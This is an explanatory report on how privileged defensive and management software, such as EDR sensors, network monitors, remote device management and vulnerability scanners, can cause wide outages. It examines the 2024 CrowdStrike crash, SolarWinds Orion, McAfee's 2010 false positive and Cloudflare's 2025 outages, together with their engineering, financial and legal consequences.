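# Privileged defensive and management software as a source of systemic failure

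## What are these tools, and why do they run with so much power?

Privileged software can read, change or stop almost anything on a computer or across a network. The operating system is one example. Organisations add others to protect and maintain their machines, including antivirus programs, network monitors, remote management tools and scanners that look for weaknesses. These products have deep access to each machine and are managed centrally, so a fault or break-in can spread to every machine that runs them. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world, according to Dekker (2025) in *Uncertainty in Security*. Four years earlier, intruders had entered US government agencies through SolarWinds Orion, a network monitor.

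Nurses on a hospital ward might use a Windows computer to read charts and order drugs. Antivirus software on it inspects files and blocks those it classifies as malicious. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software is broader. It records what programs do, checks for signs of attack, and can stop a program or disconnect the computer from the network. If someone opens an email attachment and a script starts encrypting patient files, antivirus may detect the attachment, and EDR may detect the sequence of events even if no one has seen that attachment before.

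A network monitor such as Orion tracks the switches, servers and applications that the ward computer depends on, and can also reconfigure network equipment. Remote device management lets the IT department control the computer from elsewhere. With Intune, Microsoft's management product, staff can lock a device, reset a password, start an antivirus scan, or wipe a lost computer. Microsoft also lists a command that changes the local administrator password. On some Intel hardware, remote management works even when the computer is switched off. A vulnerability scanner checks the computer for missing security patches and unsafe settings.

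Most of these products have three parts. Software installed on each machine (called the sensor in a defensive product) does the local work, a management console lets administrators send commands to many machines, and an update channel carries new code and data from the vendor. Scanners and network monitors can often work without installed software by logging in to machines over the network.

CrowdStrike's Falcon shows how the update channel works. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two kinds of delivery. A new release of the sensor changes the program. Between releases, the company sends content updates, which are files of matching rules that the installed sensor reads and applies, so it can defend against a new technique without waiting for new code. Dekker says the company sometimes sends more than one update a day. Microsoft's certification tests cover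 each Windows release of the sensor with the content files current at the time, so they do not cover files sent to that release later.

### Kernel mode, administrator rights and stored credentials

A program's power over the ward computer can come from where it runs, from the rights of the account it uses, or from the passwords it holds, and each of these fails in a different way.

Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode and the core of the operating system, the kernel, in kernel mode. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that each user-mode program has its own private range of memory addresses and cannot alter the data of other programs or of the operating system. If a hospital's charting program crashes, a nurse can reopen it while everything else keeps running. All kernel-mode code, however, shares one address space. This includes most drivers, the add-on components through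 which hardware and security products work with the operating system. A driver that writes to the wrong address can corrupt the operating system's data, and one that crashes takes down the whole computer, leaving the nurse without charts or drug orders.

A program with administrator rights has permission to install software, read other people's files and change security settings. It may still run in user mode, where a crash normally ends only that program. However, CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis*, the company's defence of its design, points out that some bugs in privileged user-mode services can also crash the machine.

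Stored credentials are the passwords and keys that one system keeps to log in to others. The hospital's scanner may hold an administrator password that works on the ward computer and every other computer in the building. Anyone who steals that password controls the ward computer, even if no part of the scanner has ever run on it.

### The case for running in the kernel

Eight days after the CrowdStrike outage, David Weston explained the reasons for kernel access in Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024). CrowdStrike gives largely the same reasons.

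The first reason to run these tools in the kernel is visibility. Programs go through the kernel to open files or start other programs, so a driver there can observe activity across the whole system. Windows notifies drivers when a program starts, and it uses what it calls filter drivers to report when a program creates, changes or deletes a file. Microsoft's analysis of crash reports from the outage found that CrowdStrike's main driver was a filter driver of this kind.

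A driver can use the same notifications to block an action as well as observe it, so it can stop the malicious script on the ward computer from starting or from writing its file to disk. A program that reads an activity log afterwards can only report that encryption has begun, by which time some of the patient files are lost.

The order in which programs start also matters. Bootkits and rootkits are malicious programs that can load before any user-mode application. CrowdStrike argues that if its sensor starts after them, they may already have altered the parts of Windows that the sensor relies on for information. Microsoft provides an official way for security drivers to load early in the boot sequence, and CrowdStrike uses it.

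Speed is a narrower argument for running in the kernel, and Microsoft and CrowdStrike rely on it to different degrees. Microsoft accepts that analysis of heavy network traffic may benefit from a kernel driver, but adds that much data collection could work well outside the kernel. CrowdStrike gives an example that is harder to handle from outside. An attacker can write ransomware whose changes to files appear only as paging, the traffic by which Windows moves memory to and from the disk. Asking a user-mode program to approve each of these operations is almost unworkable, because Windows may have moved that program's own memory to the disk and would have to page it back in first.

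The last reason these tools run with so much power is to resist being switched off. An intruder who gains administrator rights will often try to disable the security software first. Before Windows 8.1 introduced protected processes, such an intruder could easily cripple a product that ran only in user mode. CrowdStrike's driver keeps working if an attacker interferes with its user-mode service, and tries to restart the service.

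Both companies have a stake in this question. CrowdStrike was defending a design that had just failed in public, while Microsoft sells a competing product and decides what alternatives to kernel access Windows offers other vendors. Still, they agree that a strong endpoint product needed some code in the kernel on Windows as it stood in 2024, and Microsoft's own security products use kernel drivers too, which gives that claim some support.

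Weston and CrowdStrike disagree about how much code should run in the kernel. Weston says that running there gives security products more visibility and tamper resistance but makes them less resilient, since kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". He recommends keeping a minimal sensor in the kernel to collect data and enforce decisions, and moving update management and content parsing into user mode, where Windows can recover from a fault. Microsoft had done something similar with its own font-parsing code. CrowdStrike replies that fresh content lets its kernel driver meet new attacks without any change to kernel code, and that Windows still needs significant work before a robust product could do without a driver for at least some of its functions.

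The reply has force as far as enforcement goes. It is weaker on parsing, and it was while interpreting a content file that the driver crashed in July 2024. CrowdStrike also mentions a reason that has little to do with security: for simplicity, it ships a single kernel-level sensor for every version of Windows it supports, back to Windows 7. Some of the kernel code on a new hospital computer may therefore be there because a different customer has not upgraded. (On macOS and Linux the company already uses interfaces that need no kernel driver of its own.)

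### Comparable power without kernel code

Network monitors must read the state of many kinds of equipment, and each kind requires a login. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, explains that administrators commonly gave the network monitor Orion "pervasive privileges" for this reason. Orion typically used many highly privileged accounts, so an intruder who controlled it could act wherever those accounts were trusted.

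In December 2020, CISA's emergency directive *ED 21-01* required federal agencies to treat every host that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild those hosts, and reset every credential that Orion used or stored. Within a month CISA had replaced this with graded rules, because on some networks the malicious code had only contacted the intruders' servers. The first order therefore reflects what the intruders could have reached through Orion, which was much more than they did reach. A hospital in the same position would have had to rebuild ward computers because of a break-in on a server that ward staff did not know existed.

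Remote management software can do damage without a fault or malicious code, because erasing a computer is one of its ordinary functions. CISA (2026) warned American organisations about the misuse of legitimate management software after an attack on the medical technology firm Stryker on 11 March 2026. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, the attackers probably got into the firm's Intune console and reset its devices with the built-in wipe command. This matters to hospitals because healthcare organisations use this kind of software widely, for connected instruments as well as workstations, according to the trade publication 24x7.

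Vulnerability scanners are unusual among these tools because they mostly read data. Even so, Tenable's *Credentialed Scanning and Privileged Account Use* recommends giving its scanner, Nessus, an administrator account or the equivalent. Tenable explains that on Windows, a scanner without administrator rights can't reliably tell from the registry (the system's database of settings) which patches a machine has, and that the scanner has to examine the files directly. *Windows Authentication*, from the scanner maker Qualys, allows lesser rights for vulnerability scans, with fewer and less accurate checks, but requires administrator rights for compliance scans.

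Tenable describes a narrower arrangement, an account with only the permissions that the checks need, but advises against it as fragile. The checks change as new weaknesses appear, so the permissions would have to change too. Customers avoid this upkeep by giving a program that only needs to read information an account that can alter anything. Tenable instead suggests enabling this account only while scans run, changing its password often, and raising an alarm if anyone uses it at odd hours.

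### Least privilege and the trusted computing base

The standard objection to giving these tools so much power is the principle of least privilege, one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Having fewer privileged programs also means there are fewer to examine when something goes wrong.

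The principle of least privilege allows a program the access its job requires, and an EDR product's job of detecting and stopping nearly anything can justify deep access. The principle is more restrictive when applied to each component separately. A driver that blocks a malicious program needs to run in the kernel, but the code that judges whether a file looks malicious may not need to. CrowdStrike has divided the work this way since 2017, when it put its machine-learning engine for judging files into a restricted user-mode sandbox.

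Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed a less famous principle, least common mechanism, which is to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on. Such machinery has to satisfy every user, and a mistake in it can harm them all. They were writing about the users of a single computer, but an update channel that serves thousands of organisations fits the description fairly well. They treated a breach of any of their eight principles as a warning that the design needed careful review, and did not regard the principles as absolute rules.

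A related idea, the trusted computing base, helps describe what a new tool adds to the risk. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes it as the small amount of hardware and software on which security depends, as opposed to the much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. The Orange Book, a US Department of Defense standard of the 1980s, defines it more formally in its *Glossary* as all the protection mechanisms in a system that together enforce its security policy.

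When the hospital installs a sensor with a kernel driver, that driver joins the ward computer's trusted computing base. So, in effect, does anything that can change the driver's behaviour, including the content files, the console and the vendor's update servers. Stored passwords extend the base in the same way. CISA drew the boundary this way in the Orion case, counting all hosts that shared a trust relationship or any account credentials with Orion as one network. By that standard, the ward computer's security depends on many parts that the hospital doesn't control.

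### How such a tool can fail

The maker of one of these tools can cause a failure by mistake, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 was genuine, came through the proper channel, and had passed the company's own validation software.

An attacker who takes over the update channel or the console can use the tool's normal functions for their own ends. In the Orion case, the intruders inserted their code before SolarWinds signed the program, so the malicious version also carried the signature that customers used to confirm the software was authentic. At Stryker, the wipe command was a normal feature of the product, so a check for valid signatures would not have caught that attack either.

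An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the tool. SolarWinds' *Unprivileged Users can get DBO owner Access Vulnerability* describes one in Orion, unrelated to the code planted in 2020. Versions before 2020.2.4 kept the login details for Orion's database in a file that unprivileged users could read. Such a user could log in to the database, add or alter an account there, and so become an administrator of the SolarWinds applications, with whatever access the owner had given those applications.

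## How did one CrowdStrike update crash 8.5 million computers?

The update CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 was a file of detection rules with no program code in it. It crashed computers by triggering a fault that had been in the company's Windows sensor since February. One part of CrowdStrike's software defined a type of rule that could examine 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. The mismatch did not matter for five months because no rule examined the 21st.

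### The missing 21st value

The fault came with version 7.11 of the sensor, which added a template type, a kind of form built into the sensor that lists the fields a detection rule can test. CrowdStrike's analysts fill in the form to write a rule, and the company sends the finished rules to customers in numbered channel files. The new template type covered named pipes and similar mechanisms that Windows programs use to pass data to each other and that attackers sometimes abuse. CrowdStrike sent out the rules for this template type in Channel File 291.

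Each field in a rule holds a pattern, which can be specific, such as the name of a particular pipe, or a wildcard, which matches anything. When a program creates a named pipe, Windows notifies CrowdStrike's kernel driver, which puts the details of the event into a list. The driver's content interpreter then compares the list with the rules. The new template's definition file specified 21 fields, but the driver's code put only 20 values in the list.

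Wildcards hid the mismatch because they accept any value, so the interpreter does not need to look one up. According to CrowdStrike, every test case had a wildcard in the 21st field, as did the first rules it sent to customers, which worked normally. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field.

The next time Windows reported a named pipe, the interpreter tried to fetch the 21st value and read past the end of the list. Each entry in the list is the memory address of a piece of text, so the driver treated the unrelated data past the end as another address. The driver checked for an address of zero, the usual sign of a missing value, but in the crash that CrowdStrike published, the leftover data was neither zero nor a valid address. When the driver tried to read from it, Windows halted the whole computer, as it does when kernel code makes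 an error of this kind. According to the output of Microsoft's debugging tool, ordinary error-handling code could not have caught the fault.

A data file could crash the kernel because a kernel driver interpreted it, and the file determined which entry the driver would read. These data files, called channel files, have names ending in .sys, like Windows drivers, but CrowdStrike says they contain only patterns to match.

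CrowdStrike also responded to claims that an attacker could use the same bug to take over a computer. It said that the bug only reads memory, that the driver uses the result only as text to compare with a pattern, and that the interpreter is too limited to do much else. For example, the interpreter cannot change its own instructions or reach arbitrary parts of memory. Two outside security firms reviewed this analysis. CrowdStrike also listed its protections against forged channel files: the sensor accepts channel files only from a server with the right certificate, checks each file's digital fingerprint on arrival and again before loading it, and keeps the files in a folder that only administrators can change. These checks confirm that a file is the one CrowdStrike sent, so they could not stop the faulty file on 19 July, which came from CrowdStrike itself.

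Before release, a program called the content validator checked the new rules against the template's definition and passed them. The definition allowed 21 fields, so a rule that used the 21st was valid. The validator did not run the rules in the interpreter or compare the definition with what the driver actually supplied. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template months earlier, but the rule in that test matched any value in every field, so the interpreter never tried to read the 21st field, which the driver did not supply.

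### Release, withdrawal and repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on a Friday, just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27 UTC. Computers that were switched off or disconnected for that whole period were not affected.

Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, because the faulty copy was still on their disks. CrowdStrike's driver starts early to get ahead of malicious programs. When a computer restarted, the driver loaded the faulty file again, and Windows crashed once a program created a named pipe. The same sensor had to download the corrected file over the network before the next crash. Some computers stayed up long enough to do this after several restarts, but many did not.

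If a computer did not recover on its own, someone had to start it in safe mode or in Windows' recovery environment, where CrowdStrike's driver does not load, and delete the faulty file. This took minutes per machine, but a hospital might have thousands, and its IT department's usual remote management tools could not run on a computer that would not start. If the disk was encrypted, whoever was fixing the machine also needed its recovery key. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, write that the need for direct access to each computer kept many organisations down for hours or even days.

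By the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it had roughly returned to normal in under eleven days.

The 99% figure covers all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so it is not the share of crashed computers that customers had repaired. If a third of the sensors had gone down, 3% of the crashed computers could still have been out of action on 29 July. A sensor can also be back online while the service its computer provides is still broken, for example because a database still has to be restored after the crash.

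### Which of the six findings would have prevented the crash?

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists six findings, each with a remedy. Any one of the first five remedies would have prevented the crash. The last, staged rollout, would only have limited how far it spread. Some of the five are much less useful than others because they would catch little besides this particular mistake.

When CrowdStrike built the sensor, it did not check that the number of fields in a template matched the number of values the code supplied. Such a check would have exposed the error before version 7.11 reached any customer, although it catches only mismatched counts. It was also easy to add. CrowdStrike wrote one on the day of the outage, had it in use by 27 July, and confirmed that no other template had the same problem.

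The second is that the interpreter had no bounds check, so it did not confirm that an entry existed before reading it. With a bounds check, the interpreter would not have read the 21st value and the computer would have kept running. The new rule would probably have detected nothing, but CrowdStrike could have corrected that in its next update without anyone visiting a computer. The company added the check on 25 July and planned to have it in all the affected sensor versions by 9 August. This omission is the hardest to defend as engineering, because the code ran in the kernel and took its instructions from files that changed all the time, so it needed to handle a faulty file without crashing.

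The third finding is that CrowdStrike's automated tests during development used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. One case with a specific pattern there would have crashed the test machine. CrowdStrike now tests every field of every template with a specific pattern, which closes this gap, but tests like these still depend on someone choosing the right cases in advance.

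CrowdStrike describes the fourth finding as a logic error in the content validator. If the validator had worked from the 20 values that the driver supplied, it would have rejected the file. But the flawed driver would have remained on customers' computers, which would have been safe only if the validator stopped every such file in future. CrowdStrike's interim fix relied on the validator in the same way. The company changed it to allow only a wildcard in the 21st field, which kept existing sensors safe until customers received the repaired code.

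The fifth finding is the most damaging to the company. CrowdStrike tested each new template with a sample rule, but it did not run each later rule on a working sensor before sending it out. Windows programs create named pipes constantly, so a test computer that received the actual file would almost certainly have crashed within moments. This test would have worked even if nobody at CrowdStrike had known about the 21 fields or imagined such a mistake. It would also catch most other rules that crash a computer, whatever the reason.

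The sixth safeguard is staged rollout. CrowdStrike used to send this kind of content to all its customers at once. It now sends it to successively larger groups, checking for signs of trouble at each step. If it had done this on 19 July, the first group would still have crashed, but customers might have been spared entirely if that group had consisted of CrowdStrike's own computers. The company also gave customers control over when and where they receive these files. Previously, they could delay a new version of the sensor but not a new set of rules, so even a cautious hospital that always ran an older version got the faulty file with everyone else.

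The six findings in CrowdStrike's analysis explain well how the fault got past the company's checks, but less well why one bad read stopped whole computers. None of them is about running the interpreter in the kernel, and CrowdStrike defends its kernel driver in the analysis. Weston had advised against running an interpreter there, and Microsoft has since begun changing Windows to make it less necessary.

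### What the damage figures count

The day after the outage, Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The percentage is low because CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, and most home computers do not run its software. The estimate also counts a spare laptop the same as a server that an airline's crew schedules depend on. It leaves out computers that kept working but were useless because a server they relied on had crashed.

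The best-known estimate of the financial damage is $5.4 billion in direct losses for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix, an insurance firm that specialises in technology outages, modelled these losses rather than adding up what the companies had reported. The estimate leaves out smaller businesses, companies based outside the United States and government bodies. It also doesn't count the time lost by stranded passengers or by patients whose operations were postponed. The worldwide cost was therefore higher, but nobody has a reliable figure for it.

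Delta Air Lines' own figures offer a partial check on Parametrix's estimate. Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, partly offset by about $50 million saved on fuel for cancelled flights. That is about a tenth of what Parametrix estimated for the entire Fortune 500, so either Parametrix's estimate is low, or Delta was exceptional, or both. Delta was by far the worst affected American carrier, cancelling about 7,000 flights in a disruption that ran well into the following week, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. It is also suing to recover the money, which gives it a reason to estimate its losses on the high side.

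CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the cost of the mistake, and the company's own costs were much smaller. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal notes to its March 2026 annual report, records expenses from the incident of about $60 million in the financial year that ended in January 2025 and $118 million in the year after, net of expected insurance payments. Those figures do not appear to include the special terms CrowdStrike offered to keep customers. The total of $178 million is about a third of what Delta alone says it lost, and about 3% of the Parametrix estimate.

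Insurers may bear some of that cost, and they are contesting it. In July 2026, the insurer Homesite asked a federal court to declare that it owes United Airlines nothing for the outage (Romero, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, 2026). Homesite argues that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Adding up claims like these to estimate the total damage could easily count the same loss twice.

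### The hospital study

Tully and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made the most careful measurement of the outage in any one sector. They were already scanning American hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the outage with readings from the two weeks before 19 July. Every three hours, their software tried to contact each hospital's public-facing systems. They counted a hospital as disrupted when the number of systems that responded differed from its usual level by at least two standard deviations, which is more than ordinary variation would usually produce. Every two and a half hours, a separate scan contacted the interfaces that outside applications use to fetch patient records.

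Tully and colleagues found disruptions immediately after the update at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data. The evidence was clearest in the records interfaces, where the scans detected 128 outages on 19 July, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks. Of the disruptions the address scans detected, 58% ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

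The researchers then visited the web addresses of the 1,098 affected services and read the pages' code to try to work out what each service was for. They judged that 239 of them, or 22%, directly related to patient care. These included systems for monitoring unborn babies, viewing scans and giving staff access to patient records. Another 169 supported the running of the hospital, such as staff rotas and systems for tracking waiting times. More than half were either unrelated to care, such as a donations page, or impossible to identify.

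The study may count too many hospitals, because the researchers inferred the cause from the timing and did not confirm that each hospital ran CrowdStrike's software. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had a separate outage in the central United States the same night, and some hospitals may have lost systems because of it. A comparison with ordinary days helps address this problem, but the paper gives one only for the records interfaces, which account for 299 of the 759 hospitals.

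In other respects the count is probably too low. The study covered only organisations that use Epic, a common brand of health records software, and could detect only systems visible from the internet. It would have missed a ward computer that crashed behind the hospital's firewall. The study also has no data on what happened to patients. A system that stopped responding to the scans may still have worked inside the building, and staff may have managed on paper. The study therefore does not show that the outage harmed patients at the 759 hospitals, although losing records and monitors at short notice plainly raises the risk of mistakes.

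### Delta's lawsuit and CrowdStrike's defence

Most of the people who sued over the outage have had little success so far. A federal judge in Texas dismissed a claim by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026, and they did not appeal. Airline passengers who sued CrowdStrike for negligence lost in June 2025, and their appeal was still pending in March 2026. Passengers who sued Delta have done better. In January 2026 a judge let them pursue some claims that the court had previously dismissed, as Caulder reported in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (2026). The US Justice Department had asked CrowdStrike about the outage and about its accounting for some sales. It closed its inquiry in September 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *CrowdStrike (CRWD) is Clearing Hurdles. Can its Financial Momentum Do the Rest?*. The Securities and Exchange Commission's questions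 remained unresolved.

Delta's lawsuit could test how much a security vendor owes its customers. The airline sued in Georgia in October 2024, alleging that CrowdStrike had released the update without adequate testing or a staged rollout, and had installed it on Delta's computers without the airline's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike replies that Delta made its own problems worse. Other airlines recovered faster, and both CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of offers of help. This argument affects how much of the $500 million CrowdStrike is responsible for, but it doesn't explain the crash.

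In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed part of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead. Delta may pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, the latter based on the allegation that CrowdStrike forced the update through an unauthorised back door. The judge dismissed some of the fraud allegations, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) describes much of the lawsuit as surviving, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes a much narrower case in which the contract may cap any damages. The judge called the standard for surviving at this stage "indulgent", as quoted by AirlineGeeks. The judge had to assume that Delta's allegations were true, and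 did not decide whether they were.

The cap on CrowdStrike's liability could matter more than anything else in Delta's lawsuit. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), which is about a fiftieth of Delta's claim. CrowdStrike has also sued to limit its liability under the service agreement, according to the encyclopedia entry *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*. Courts often refuse to apply such limits to gross negligence, so how much Delta can recover may depend largely on whether it can prove gross negligence.

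In Georgia, gross negligence is roughly a failure to take even slight care. CrowdStrike can point to its 12 test cases, stress test and validator as evidence of some care. Delta argues, according to a passage of the ruling quoted by Reuters, that testing the update "on one computer before its deployment" would have exposed the error. CrowdStrike's own fifth finding supports that factual claim. Whether skipping the test was gross negligence is for the court to decide, and in March 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence.

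## Do defensive tools cause wide outages without kernel access?

Defensive tools have caused wide outages with no fault in the kernel. A security product can disable a computer by removing a file that Windows needs, and a service that filters web traffic can take websites offline through a fault on its own servers. CrowdStrike's faulty file, by contrast, stopped whole computers because a kernel driver read it.

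### False positives and automatic removal

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its business customers a routine update of detection rules. One rule was meant to catch the virus W32/Wecorl.a, which attacks Windows system files. On computers running a common version of Windows XP, the rule also matched svchost.exe, a part of Windows that runs many background services.

A false positive occurs when a security product classifies a harmless file or action as malicious. It may produce only a mistaken warning, but McAfee's software quarantined or deleted the file it had misclassified. Microsoft (2010) warned customers that their computers would then restart repeatedly and might crash.

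The computers also lost their network connections. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, reported that McAfee's management console seemed to have spread the bad rules faster, and could not undo the damage because it could no longer reach the affected machines. One reader replied that the console had at least stopped the rules from spreading further. Technicians had to repair most of the broken computers one at a time by starting them in safe mode, installing a correction and, if svchost.exe was gone, copying it back. CrowdStrike's customers did much the same in 2024.

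About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries, according to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*. Police in Kentucky had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars.

McAfee said the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business accounts. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* contrasted this with a report that a single multinational had 50,000 computers restarting. Both could be true, since one account can cover many machines. The head of a firm helping with the repairs estimated about 30 minutes of work per computer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. At that rate, the multinational would have needed 25,000 hours of labour, or more than 12 years of one technician's working time.

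McAfee said that a recent change to its testing environment had let the faulty file through. An earlier McAfee update, in July 2009, had also wrongly flagged vital system files and brought computers to a halt, although Virus Bulletin's *Serious false positive hits users of old McAfee engines* (2009) reported that the problem seemed to affect only customers with an old version of the scanner.

Antivirus products commonly use a kernel driver to watch files, but the McAfee outage did not require a driver to malfunction. The scanner followed its rules. It would have removed the same file if McAfee had moved all its code into user mode and kept the right to remove system files.

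Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, caused a milder failure of this kind on 13 January 2023. One of its optional rules blocks Office macros from calling certain Windows functions. After an update, the rule began to match ordinary shortcuts, and Defender deleted them from Start menus and taskbars. The programs were still installed, but many users could no longer find them.

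Microsoft soon corrected the rule, but this did not restore the deleted shortcuts. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) gave customers a script that rebuilt some of them, partly from Windows' backup copies. The script was on its fifth version ten days after the mistake.

A wrong classification is much easier to correct if the tool has only blocked something. On 2 September 2026, Defender's link checker for Office 365 classified Google search links in emails and Teams messages as malicious and blocked them for about seven and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*. Microsoft corrected the classification in its cloud service, and the links worked again as the fix spread, without anyone having to repair a computer.

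### One wrongful isolation a day, or 10,000 at once

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 computers, and its EDR product can disconnect any of them from the network. If the product has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly disconnecting each computer on any given day, it will wrongly disconnect one computer a day on average.

If these errors are independent, the daily number stays close to that average. The product isolates no computers on about 37% of days, and it isolates ten or more on the same day about once in 25,000 years. A small IT department could cope with this indefinitely.

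If all 10,000 computers instead hold the same file, and the product isolates any computer on which it finds a malicious file, one wrong verdict on the shared file isolates them all. If the chance of that verdict is also 1 in 10,000 a day, the average is still one wrongful isolation a day. But all 10,000 computers would be isolated at once, about every 27 years on average.

A buyer who compared products by their average rate of false positives per computer could not tell these two cases apart. The people doing the repairs certainly could. At half an hour per computer, the independent errors take up half an hour of work on an average day. The shared error takes 5,000 hours, which would keep ten technicians busy for about three months. (Isolation is usually quicker to undo than this, provided the console can still reach the isolated computers. McAfee's console could not.)

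Real products fall between the two cases. Some false positives depend on what a particular user is doing, while others involve files that almost every computer has. Svchost.exe was one of the most widely shared files, so the McAfee outage was close to the second case. The same arithmetic applies whether a hand-written rule or a language model produces the verdict.

### Cloudflare's oversized file, 18 November 2025

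Cloudflare is an American company whose servers stand between websites and their visitors. The servers pass on legitimate requests, block attacks and store copies of pages close to the people reading them. If they fail, a customer's website can become unreachable even while the customer's own servers are working. Cloudflare estimates that roughly 20% of websites use its services.

One of Cloudflare's products tries to tell human visitors from bots (automated programs). A machine-learning model scores each request, and customers can write rules that block requests based on their scores. The model relies on a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request it uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

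Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in a database's permissions, which its engineers had made partly to improve security. The program that built the feature file queried the database for a list of columns without specifying which part of the database to search. Before the change, the query returned each column once. Afterwards it also returned columns from a set of underlying tables, so the file contained many duplicates.

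The proxy, the program that handles traffic, reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size and held more than 200 features. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so one of these figures must be imprecise, but the file was certainly over the limit.

When Cloudflare's proxy read the file, its check on input size detected too many features. The proxy's programmers had not written any way to carry on from that error, so the program stopped and visitors saw an error page. CrowdStrike's driver, by contrast, had crashed because it lacked a bounds check.

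Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which kept passing traffic after receiving the same file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore turned away many human visitors, while those whose rules did not use it noticed nothing.

The failure was hard to diagnose because the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, so at first each new file could be good or bad, depending on which part of the database it came from. Engineers suspected an attack, and this seemed more likely because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

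Cloudflare's own access controls also hindered the repair by keeping some employees from the tools they needed. The customers' control panel used another Cloudflare product, Turnstile, to check that the person logging in was human. Turnstile had failed too, so most customers who were not already logged in could not reach the settings they needed to route around the problem.

The first errors appeared between 11:20 and 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after Cloudflare restored an older copy of the file. The main disruption therefore lasted about three hours, although *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan Cloudflare published a month later, gives about two hours and ten minutes. The last affected services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019 and said it stopped most of the company's core traffic, but gave no percentage.

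The proxy is an ordinary program, not part of the operating system, but it was the only route to the customers' websites.

### A protective change, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a critical vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Its firewall inspected only the first 128 kilobytes of each incoming request. Engineers began gradually raising this limit to one megabyte so that the firewall could check larger requests, and they watched for problems as they did so.

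During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic and they did not need it at the time, so they switched it off through a system that reaches every Cloudflare server within seconds.

The off switch worked by skipping a rule. Cloudflare had used it many times, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules. When it did, the older version of the proxy skipped the rule correctly, but then looked for the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so the proxy returned an error instead of the website. The bug had been in the code for years.

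The failure began at 08:47 UTC and lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it affected about 28% of the company's web traffic. Only customers on the older proxy who used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules lost service. The newer proxy, which had failed outright in November, did not have this bug. If Cloudflare had finished moving customers to the newer proxy earlier, it would have prevented the December outage but made the November one worse.

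The engineers had moved quickly on the change that looked harmless, although they had been careful with the one that looked risky. Cloudflare had promised after November to stop sending such changes everywhere at once, but it did not finish that work until 2026.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a defensive tool breaks, it can fail open, letting activity continue unprotected, or fail closed, stopping the activity. Cloudflare's newer proxy failed closed in November, although nobody seems to have decided that it should. The company later concluded that the proxy should have let traffic through with a default bot score. At worst, customers would then have had less accurate bot detection for a few hours.

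MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues software weaknesses, lists failing open as a weakness because a product that falls back to a less secure state is easier to attack and may give administrators a false sense of security. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to crash the product deliberately, because they can then get past it.

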